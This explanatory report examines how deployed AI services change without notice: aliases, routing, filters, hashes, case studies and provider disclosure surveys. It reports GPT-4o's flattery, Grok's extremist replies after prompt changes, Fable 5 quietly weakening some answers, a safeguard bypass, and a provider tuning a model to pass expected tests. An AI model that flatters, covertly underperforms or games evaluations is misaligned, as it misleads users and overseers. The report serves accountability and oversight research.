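# Preventing the silent replacement or shutdown of deployed AI models

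## What a deployed AI service consists of and how it can change without notice

A hosted AI model runs on a company's own computers, and other people use it over the internet through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Users send text and get text back, but never hold a copy of the model. The company that runs it, the operator, can therefore replace it, alter it or switch it off, and users have little except the answers by which to judge whether it has changed.

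Unannounced changes to a deployed model matter to anyone who relies on earlier findings about it. A researcher may report how often a named model refuses dangerous requests, an auditor may certify it before release, and a firm may test it and build a product on it. All of them assume that the name will keep referring to the same model. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to make that assumption safer: statistical tests that compare a service's answers over time, public logs that an operator cannot secretly rewrite, hardware that reports which software it has loaded, cryptographic proofs, legal duties to give notice, and hosting spread across several parties.

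How well a safeguard against silent changes works depends on what is changing, which is often not the model itself. The *deployed configuration* is everything that shapes a service's answers: the weights (the billions of numbers produced by training), the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before the user's text), filters, routing, tools such as web search, sampling settings and serving software. An operator can change any of these without changing the rest.

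### One request from end to end

Each request to an AI service names a model, and the service maps that name to a particular version. An *alias* is a name that the provider may point at successive versions. A *snapshot* is a version that the provider says is fixed, usually with a date in its name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company routed the alias gpt-5.6 to a model called gpt-5.6-sol when it released the family in July 2026. In January 2026 OpenAI moved gpt-realtime-mini, an alias for a voice model, from an October 2025 snapshot to a December 2025 one, and told developers which dated name to use if they wanted the old version. It also repointed chat-latest, an alias that follows the model in ChatGPT, in August, October and November 2026, but its announcements give no dated name for the outgoing version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten releases in nineteen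 months under the single name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Developers can't always tell from a name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 as a fixed snapshot.

The next component is the router, a program that assigns each message to a model or a group of servers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), ChatGPT's router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI kept retraining it on signals such as users switching models by hand. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions handled further messages. A month later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI was testing another rule, which could send individual emotionally sensitive messages to a different model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

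Routing errors can also change the service users receive. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests on 5 August 2025, sending them to servers meant for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed no problem.

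The operator then adds its system prompt and default settings. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In March it had also lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, and a faulty update had begun deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions. The model names stayed the same, and none of the changes reached developers who called the same models through the API. One model name can therefore refer to different services, depending on how users reach the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) recorded a similar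 split in xAI's Grok 4, whose answers changed on the website while its API scores stayed stable.

A deployed AI service includes filters as well as the main model. Many are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for forbidden content, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how they can decline a request before the main model answers it. They check more than the user's message, including memory, files and web search results, according to an Anthropic help page. A new filter can change a service considerably while the model's name stays the same, as happened twice with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier within weeks of learning that researchers had found a way around the old one. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before.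 Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change to a biology filter that lets more benign questions through.

The request then reaches the weights. Further training can alter them, as when OpenAI made GPT-4o markedly more flattering in April 2025 without changing its name. *Quantization*, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost, can also alter them. Two hosts may offer the same openly released model at different precisions, and Abraham and Bucknall found that most hosts do not publish the precision they use.

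A model's weights yield a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the serving software picks a token and repeats the process. In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code that picks the token, removing an old workaround that had been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes the shortcut returned completely wrong candidates, so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next even though the weights had not changed. Repairs also change results. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its GPT-6 models processed images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

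A promise not to change a model snapshot covers less than users may think. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It adds that such a change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently.

### Silent updates and substitution

A *silent update* is a change that affects users' results and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and a date. This follows Abraham and Bucknall's working definition, which does not require secrecy. OpenAI's January repointing was not silent, because OpenAI named both snapshots. Anthropic's routing error was silent, and Anthropic itself did not know about it for weeks, so a duty to disclose changes would not have helped during that time. The image fix is harder to classify. OpenAI announced and dated it but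 kept the same model name, so a result recorded under that name alone could come from before or after the fix.

*Model substitution* means serving a different model, or a cheaper variant, under the advertised name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for it among "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They traced 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with the known response patterns of candidate models. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through all three resellers. A gap that large proves that the buyer is not getting the official service, but it doesn't prove substitution, since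 an unstable relay could also lower a score. Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only where the answers matched a specific other model, and even then they draw no conclusion about intent.

### When a name is a stable reference

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines the stability that users want from a model name. It calls the name an identifier, *i*, and the rule that maps the name to a configuration a resolution, *r*. A context, *C*, is the set of occasions someone cares about, which may be defined by a period of time, a country, a group of users, or a combination of these. The identifier is stable over *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every occasion *c* in *C*. A name can therefore be stable over an afternoon but not over a year, or within one country but not across several.

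Git, the system most programmers use to keep the history of their code, has several ways to refer to a version, and some are more fixed than others. A branch is a name designed to move to the newest saved version each time someone adds one, so it isn't evidence of what the code was at an earlier date. A tag marks a fixed point such as a release, but only by convention, since people with access can move or delete it. A commit hash is computed from the content itself, so new content gets a new hash and the old hash can't be reassigned to it. Model aliases behave like branches, while snapshots behave like tags because users have to trust the provider to keep them fixed. Among the sixteen providers and hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only the host Replicate identified versions by a hash of their content.

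The definition allows a name to resolve to nothing, so a retired model whose name returns an error everywhere counts as perfectly stable. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore require, for any claim about a model, that its name still resolve to something.

Deciding how small a change counts as a new configuration is harder. If hardware and serving software are part of the configuration, then a snapshot that runs on two kinds of chip is, strictly speaking, unstable. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names for two months in 2026 and recorded the configuration label returned with each answer. Even the steadiest snapshot returned 37 different labels. OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what the label covers, so the count shows that the underlying system kept changing, but not whether the answers did. Ristea and Mavroudis define failure in terms of "materially different"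 configurations, and any practical scheme will have to settle which differences are material.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data of any length. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. According to the Secure Hash Standard from NIST, the US standards institute, any change to the data will very probably change the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash.

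A cryptographic hash lets a company commit to a file without revealing it. Suppose the company finishes training a model in March, computes the hash of the weights file and publishes the 64-character result, which tells outsiders nothing useful about the weights. In September, an auditor gets access to the file that the service is supposed to run and computes its hash. If the two hashes match, the file is identical to the March one. Changing even a single weight would change the hash, and the company has no feasible way to build an altered file that produces the original hash.

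Real models consist of many files, including configuration files as well as weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry format that lists every file with a hash identifying its content. The publisher signs the whole list with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it. If someone swaps a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they also edit the list, the signature check fails. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes adding a public log of signatures, so that a rogue insider cannot release a model in the company's name without leaving a trace.

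Hashes and signatures don't show which model produced a given answer. A company can publish the right hash, sign it properly and then serve a quantized copy. An auditor who has the file can check it against the hash, but an API user has to trust that the company's servers loaded that file. A hash also doesn't show how much a model has changed, since a slightly compressed copy and a sabotaged one both fail to match.

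### Three aims, and who might act

*Detecting* a change means finding out that it happened. *Preventing* one means making it hard for a single party to carry out, for instance by requiring two people to sign every release. *Keeping a model available* means ensuring that it keeps running even if its operator stops. An arrangement can achieve one of these and do nothing for the others. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and a sister model, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The suspension was obvious to users, but hashes and logs could not have kept the service running. A second host can sometimes keep a model available. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, Amazon's Bedrock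 platform listed the model until September, as Abraham and Bucknall note. But a second host gives no assurance that either copy is unaltered.

The parties who might change a service differ in their motives and in how far they would cooperate with a check. A reseller that swaps in a cheaper model keeps the savings and will not volunteer for an audit. An insider or intruder might replace a weights file or edit a system prompt without the company's knowledge, in which case the operator is a victim and has reason to welcome controls. Governments can order a withdrawal, as in June 2026, or press for a change, and Anthropic worked closely with US officials to build its new Fable 5 filter.

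Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance by the provider, with no intent to deceive, as the ordinary case. Providers can also hold things back on purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would quietly weaken its answers to some requests about AI development, which Anthropic had disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page document. The worst case that Ristea and Mavroudis consider is a provider that changes the service and tunes the new version to answer the expected test questions just as the old one did. If the provider can recognise those questions, no number of them will expose the change.

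Most changes are made for good reasons, and some are urgent. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe ways around its safeguards as soon as it has confirmed their severity. In August 2025, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and it affected users of one model for about a week until Anthropic rolled it back. A rule that froze every configuration, or required a month's notice before any change, would have prolonged that fault.

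A sensible rule would let the operator change the service within the hour but require it to record what it changed, when and on whose authority, in a form it cannot later rewrite. The operator could delay revealing sensitive details. For example, it could publish the hash of a new filter immediately and let an auditor inspect the filter later. Before hashing a short text such as a system prompt, it should add random data so that outsiders cannot identify the text by hashing likely wordings until one matches.

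## Case reports of models altered, rerouted or withdrawn

Where there is no record of changes to deployed models, outsiders learn about them mainly when a change goes badly enough to need explaining. The evidence is usually the company's own account, press coverage from the same week and whatever users saved. The company's account is often the main source, and sometimes the only one.

### Alterations: GPT-4o and Grok

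On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The API did not get the new version, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). The new version praised almost anything a user wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to soften the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to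 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI attributes the fault to how it trained the update. It trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April version added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Before launch, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, relying on the evaluation scores and user results, and later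 said that this was the wrong decision.

The system prompt may have contributed too. When OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin announced the first fix, he wrote that the company had launched with a system message "that had unintended behavior effects". Someone outside OpenAI had extracted the prompt before and after the fix, and the programmer Simon Willison published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). In its long account, OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as part of the repair. Outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the new weights and how much from the prompt.

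It is also unclear when the fault began. OpenAI completed the rollback about four days after completing the update. But that Sunday Altman, quoted by BGR, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so some of the flattery probably predates 24 April. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, users could not tell which version they were talking to, and researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

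This only just met Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update. The model kept the bare name GPT-4o, but Altman had given the date and the release notes had a short paragraph about the change. The Decoder (2025) remarked at the time that the update came without an official changelog. OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the change proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. One sign that it kept this promise is a dated entry in its *Model Release Notes* for a January 2026 system prompt change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

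The promise to publish more went less smoothly at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users there. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

In February 2025 someone at xAI instructed Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had pushed the change without asking for confirmation. xAI reversed it as soon as users began to point it out, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*. Babuschkin added that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

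The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in its replies. xAI's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), described an unauthorised edit that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit had bypassed the company's code review. According to IT-Online, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

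The third incident followed less than two months later and had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, which gave Grok old instructions that the company had meant to abandon. These included a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to follow the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist threads. Grok praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and that the update ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. xAI then tested the instructions to find which lines were responsible, and published its explanation late that Friday.

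By July, the public was supposed to be able to review every change to Grok's prompt. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the "politically correct" line that xAI had blamed and did not find it. xAI was copying prompts into the repository by hand, and he recommended that each deployment update it automatically. The May remedies were designed for an employee editing the prompt file. They did little about code that could assemble a different prompt from old parts, and people reading the GitHub page would have had no warning of such a change.

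xAI did go on publishing for a while. In mid-July it posted further changes as separate entries, including one that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, as Willison (2025) recorded. By November the repository covered Grok 4 on the web and on X, the bot that replies to posts, and the text that xAI adds to API requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found nothing similar at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic publishes and logs the prompts for its chat apps, but the log does not extend to the API. In late May 2026 the tracking site behind SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* showed that xAI's last change to the repository was six months old. Perhaps the prompts had not changed in that time, or perhaps xAI had stopped uploading them, and the repository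 offers no way to tell. Willison (2026) had by then described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

A later Grok case lacked even a partial record. In late December 2025, press reports revealed that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded a correction. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which later contained the fix. A regulator would need to know both to confirm that the fault is gone.

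### Rerouting: Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with rerouting built in. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners, and differs from it in its safeguards. Classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). At launch, requests that triggered a classifier went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice.

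For one more category, the development of frontier language models, Anthropic at first quietly weakened the model's answers, as mentioned earlier. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted before Anthropic revised it, listed the possible methods: rewriting the user's prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

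Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that enforcing them through safeguards would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break them. It expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Fortune, critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. This objection is strong for anyone who measures models, because a researcher testing how well Fable 5 could design training software would have recorded the weakened answers as the model's real ability.

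Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces statements in which the company apologised and explained its original decision. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, which let the company ship quickly with few false alarms. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests. Anthropic recorded the change in the system card's changelog on 11 June.

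Anthropic had described the hidden safeguard in a dated document about a named model, which is how critics found out about it, so it was not a silent update in the usual sense. But users could not tell whether a particular answer had been weakened, and a general disclosure could not change that.

Anthropic's apps currently rerun a flagged request on an Opus model, show a notice and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

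Developers who use the API get a refusal by default, usually with the category that triggered it, and have to opt in to any fallback. If they opt in, the response names the model that answered and includes a marker where one model took over from another. However, Anthropic's documentation says that for about an hour after a fallback, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. No model has refused those requests, so the responses carry no marker, and a program that looks only for the marker will wrongly attribute them to Fable. The field that names the serving model is still correct. Inspect, the testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model served each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains, so evaluators can separate Fable's answers from the fallback model's.

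The fallback model has also changed. Anthropic's help page now lists Opus 5 as the substitute for flagged requests in biology, chemistry and frontier model development, with Opus 4.8 still listed for hacking. A test of "Fable 5 with fallbacks" from June and one from the autumn can therefore involve different pairs of models. Testers can identify the models from the labels, provided they saved them and the labels sent by Anthropic's servers are accurate.

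On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash and announced that it was phasing out the larger V4 Pro. DeepSeek (2026) stated that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September, all requests for deepseek-v4-pro would go to V4.1 Flash, at V4.1 Flash's price, until a V4.1 Pro was ready. It justified the change by saying that the new model beat V4 Pro on performance, cost, speed and total running time, in its own tests and in those of outside parties. In an email to customers, which a user posted as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (lionkor, 2026), DeepSeek invited them to report any problems they found when comparing the two models.

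The plan had little in common with the resellers' substitutions that Zhang and colleagues looked for. DeepSeek named both models, gave the hour of the change and would have charged the new model's rate. But customers had four days to prepare, and a program that asked for deepseek-v4-pro after the change would have kept working but received another model's answers. Redirecting requests spares customers an outage, but those who miss the notice get no error to prompt them to retest. Retesting matters because a model that does better on average can still do worse at the one task a customer's product depends on.

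Before the deadline, DeepSeek dropped its plan to route V4 Pro requests to Flash. According to the vendor Yotta Labs (2026), DeepSeek's API documentation now states that it has "decided to continue" with V4 Pro. Reports from the day of the announcement, such as TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), therefore describe the abandoned plan. DeepSeek did go ahead with a smaller rerouting on 10 September, when it retired V4 Flash and an experimental vision model and, "for compatibility", temporarily pointed their old names at V4.1 Flash. As a result, requests for deepseek-v4-flash, which looks like the name of a fixed version, went to its successor.

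### Withdrawal: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The export control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the American use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality.

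By Anthropic's account, the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details, so what is known of the government's reasoning comes largely from a company that disagreed with it. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompting, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. There is a serious argument for acting on such a report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep those abilities from the general public. If the safeguards had a flaw, officials could not know on the first day how serious it was, and attackers would have more time to find it while the model stayed available.

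Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such techniques, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set by statute.

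Anthropic's comparison is the most useful evidence in the dispute. If a model as small as Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, the report did not show that Mythos-level abilities had escaped. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It did so over the two weeks after the order, so the result is better evidence about whether the suspension should have continued than about whether it was reasonable when ordered, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

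The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it was suspended. Anthropic restored it first on its own apps and API, and said that the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as soon as possible. The suspension had evidently reached those platforms too, so distribution through several companies did not protect users from an order addressed to the developer.

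When Fable 5 returned, its weights may well have been the same, but the service now included the stricter classifier. A firm that had tested a programming assistant on Fable 5 on 11 June and switched it on again on 1 July would have seen more of its harmless requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this when it announced the return, but the model's name did not change, as with OpenAI's image fix, so test results need to include the date of the test.

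A case report may also need to name the platform. On 6 August Anthropic updated the biology classifier in its apps and on its own developer platform, with the other cloud platforms to follow. Until those were updated, a biologist could get an answer from Fable 5 on one platform and have the same question blocked on another.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What changed | How it came to light | How long it lasted | Disclosure |
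|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, and probably the system prompt | Users' complaints and OpenAI's monitoring | About four days, perhaps longer for some of the flattery | Date announced, no version named, effect not described |
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Users pointed it out | Until users complained | Silent |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Political replies on X | xAI explained it within about two days | Silent |
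| Grok, July 2025 | Code that fed old instructions to the model | Antisemitic replies on X | 16 hours | Silent, and missing from the published prompts |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026 | Prompt, internal steering or extra training, for some requests | Critics read the system card | Two days until Anthropic announced its removal | Disclosed as a policy, hidden in each answer |
| Fable 5's visible fallback, from June 2026 | Routing to an Opus model | Notice to the user | Still in use | Disclosed in each answer |
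| DeepSeek V4 Pro, September 2026 | Planned routing to V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek's notice | Cancelled before it began | Disclosed four days ahead |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Access | Anthropic's statement | 19 days for Fable 5 | Ordered by the US government, announced the same day |
| Fable 5's return, July 2026 | Cybersecurity classifier | Anthropic's announcement | From 1 July | Disclosed the day before |

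These cases are not representative of all the changes operators make, because each became known through symptoms that were hard to miss or an announcement by the operator. People noticed Grok's faults quickly partly because it answers in public, where thousands can see the same strange reply and discuss it. Most AI services answer each user separately, so if an update made a model slightly worse at reading contracts, each user would see a few poor answers and might blame the question. Even the operator can miss such a fault, as Anthropic did with its routing error.

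Case reports can't show how often silent changes go unnoticed, however many are collected, because nobody writes up the unnoticed ones. To estimate the rate, somebody has to choose a set of services in advance and keep testing them whether or not anyone complains. Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found changes. They also observe that most such services have no outside monitoring.

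## Observation of live services: what providers disclose and what measurements show

Several research groups have examined a set of services, using the same method for each service. Some read what providers publish to see whether an outsider could use it to trace a change. This shows how much a provider is prepared to disclose, even in a period when nothing has changed. Other groups send a service the same requests many times and compare the responses. This can detect a change that nobody disclosed, but it seldom identifies which part of the deployed configuration was responsible.

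### What providers publish

The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) is the most detailed survey of provider documents on this subject. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that run models from several developers (Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). It scores each company out of 37 points on 29 questions, such as whether customers can fix their requests to one snapshot, how much notice they get before a model is retired, and whether a safety report names the exact version tested.

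One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a passage for each score. A co-author then checked whether this evidence justified the scores, but did not score the companies independently. This check was more likely to catch a point awarded on weak evidence than a document the first rater had missed. Abraham and Bucknall partly made up for this by searching for counterexamples on questions where every company had scored zero, so those zeros are among the best-supported results.

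The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI earned the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere earned 22 points, but this was a slightly larger share of its possible total than OpenAI's score, because Cohere has no consumer chatbot and two questions did not apply to it. Meta's score may understate its practices, because Meta kept its API in preview or behind a waiting list for parts of the study. The individual answers are more informative than the totals, which combine matters as different as retirement notices and random-number settings.

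| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to fix requests to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the change log | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
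| A way to check that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
| The dated snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Change logs are common, but companies use them mostly for launches and prices. Only three or four of the nine companies record how an existing model's behaviour has changed (Abraham and Bucknall give both figures). A developer who reads every entry will hear about new models, but may never learn that the model they already use has started to refuse more requests.

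An earlier survey found a similar pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about topics ranging from training data to usage policies. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. All 13 developers published a change log, but six disclosed no protocol for versioning and retiring models. Four of those six (DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI) are also in the Scorecard, where none earned more than 15 points.

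A company's general openness, including about how it built a model, is a poor guide to how much it discloses about later changes to that model. AI21 came third of 13 in the Transparency Index, with 66 points out of 100, but second to last in the Scorecard. Companies can also disclose less over time. In 2024 Amazon told the Index's researchers that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate. A year later, it reported that it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models. The two surveys are not fully independent, because Abraham and Bucknall drew some of their questions from the Index. Wan and colleagues assessed the models that were current in May 2025.

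### Linking a safety report to the served model

A safety evaluation is useful to customers only if they are using the model that the company evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between the evaluated model and the one customers use a chain of custody, after the records that show who has handled a piece of evidence. They checked whether the latest safety report from each of nine companies named a unique version, whether customers could still call that version, and whether the report gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. They found no complete chain at any of the companies.

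A company can publish a great deal about a model without making clear which deployed version it describes. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for several variants. The card calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but API customers request dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't connect the two sets of names. If an auditor calls the dated snapshot and measures a different refusal rate from the one in the card, the model may have changed, or the auditor may have tested a different model from the start.

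Anthropic came closest to documenting a complete chain from the model it evaluated to the one customers use. Its recent model IDs refer to fixed snapshots, and it states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous abilities, it reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the score may come from a model that customers cannot call. Anthropic is the only one of nine companies to get credit for naming the evaluated snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall describe that credit as partial.

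Even if a snapshot were perfectly named, customers would have to take the company's word for what they are being served. An API usually returns a model name with each answer, but the provider's own servers supply that name, and no company offers a public way to check the weights, system prompt and filters behind it. Six of the nine companies publish safety comparisons between successive versions, but customers cannot check that what they are served is what was tested. This does not show that any company serves something other than what it tested.

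### The same model at different hosts

The problem grows when several companies host the same model. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 from its own API in September 2025, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until August 2026, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice that explained the difference. Azure OpenAI applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so a question that a GPT-5 model answers through OpenAI's API may be blocked on Azure. Both differences come from the hosts' documentation, and the Scorecard does not measure how far the answers differ.

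Numerical precision also varies. Together AI publishes the precision of individual models it serves, and lists OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b as running in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per number. Groq serves the same weights without publishing the precision, and the other five hosts do not publish theirs either. Abraham and Bucknall argue that Together AI's example shows that the obstacle to disclosure is a choice about documentation rather than a technical limit. The argument is convincing for precision, because a host has to know which format it is running and could easily add a label.

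Replicate goes further by identifying each model version with a content hash and keeping older versions available. A researcher can publish the hash with a result, and a reader can later request that exact version. This prevents the kind of confusion that arose when DeepSeek served ten releases under one name. A company that keeps its weights secret could publish such identifiers too.

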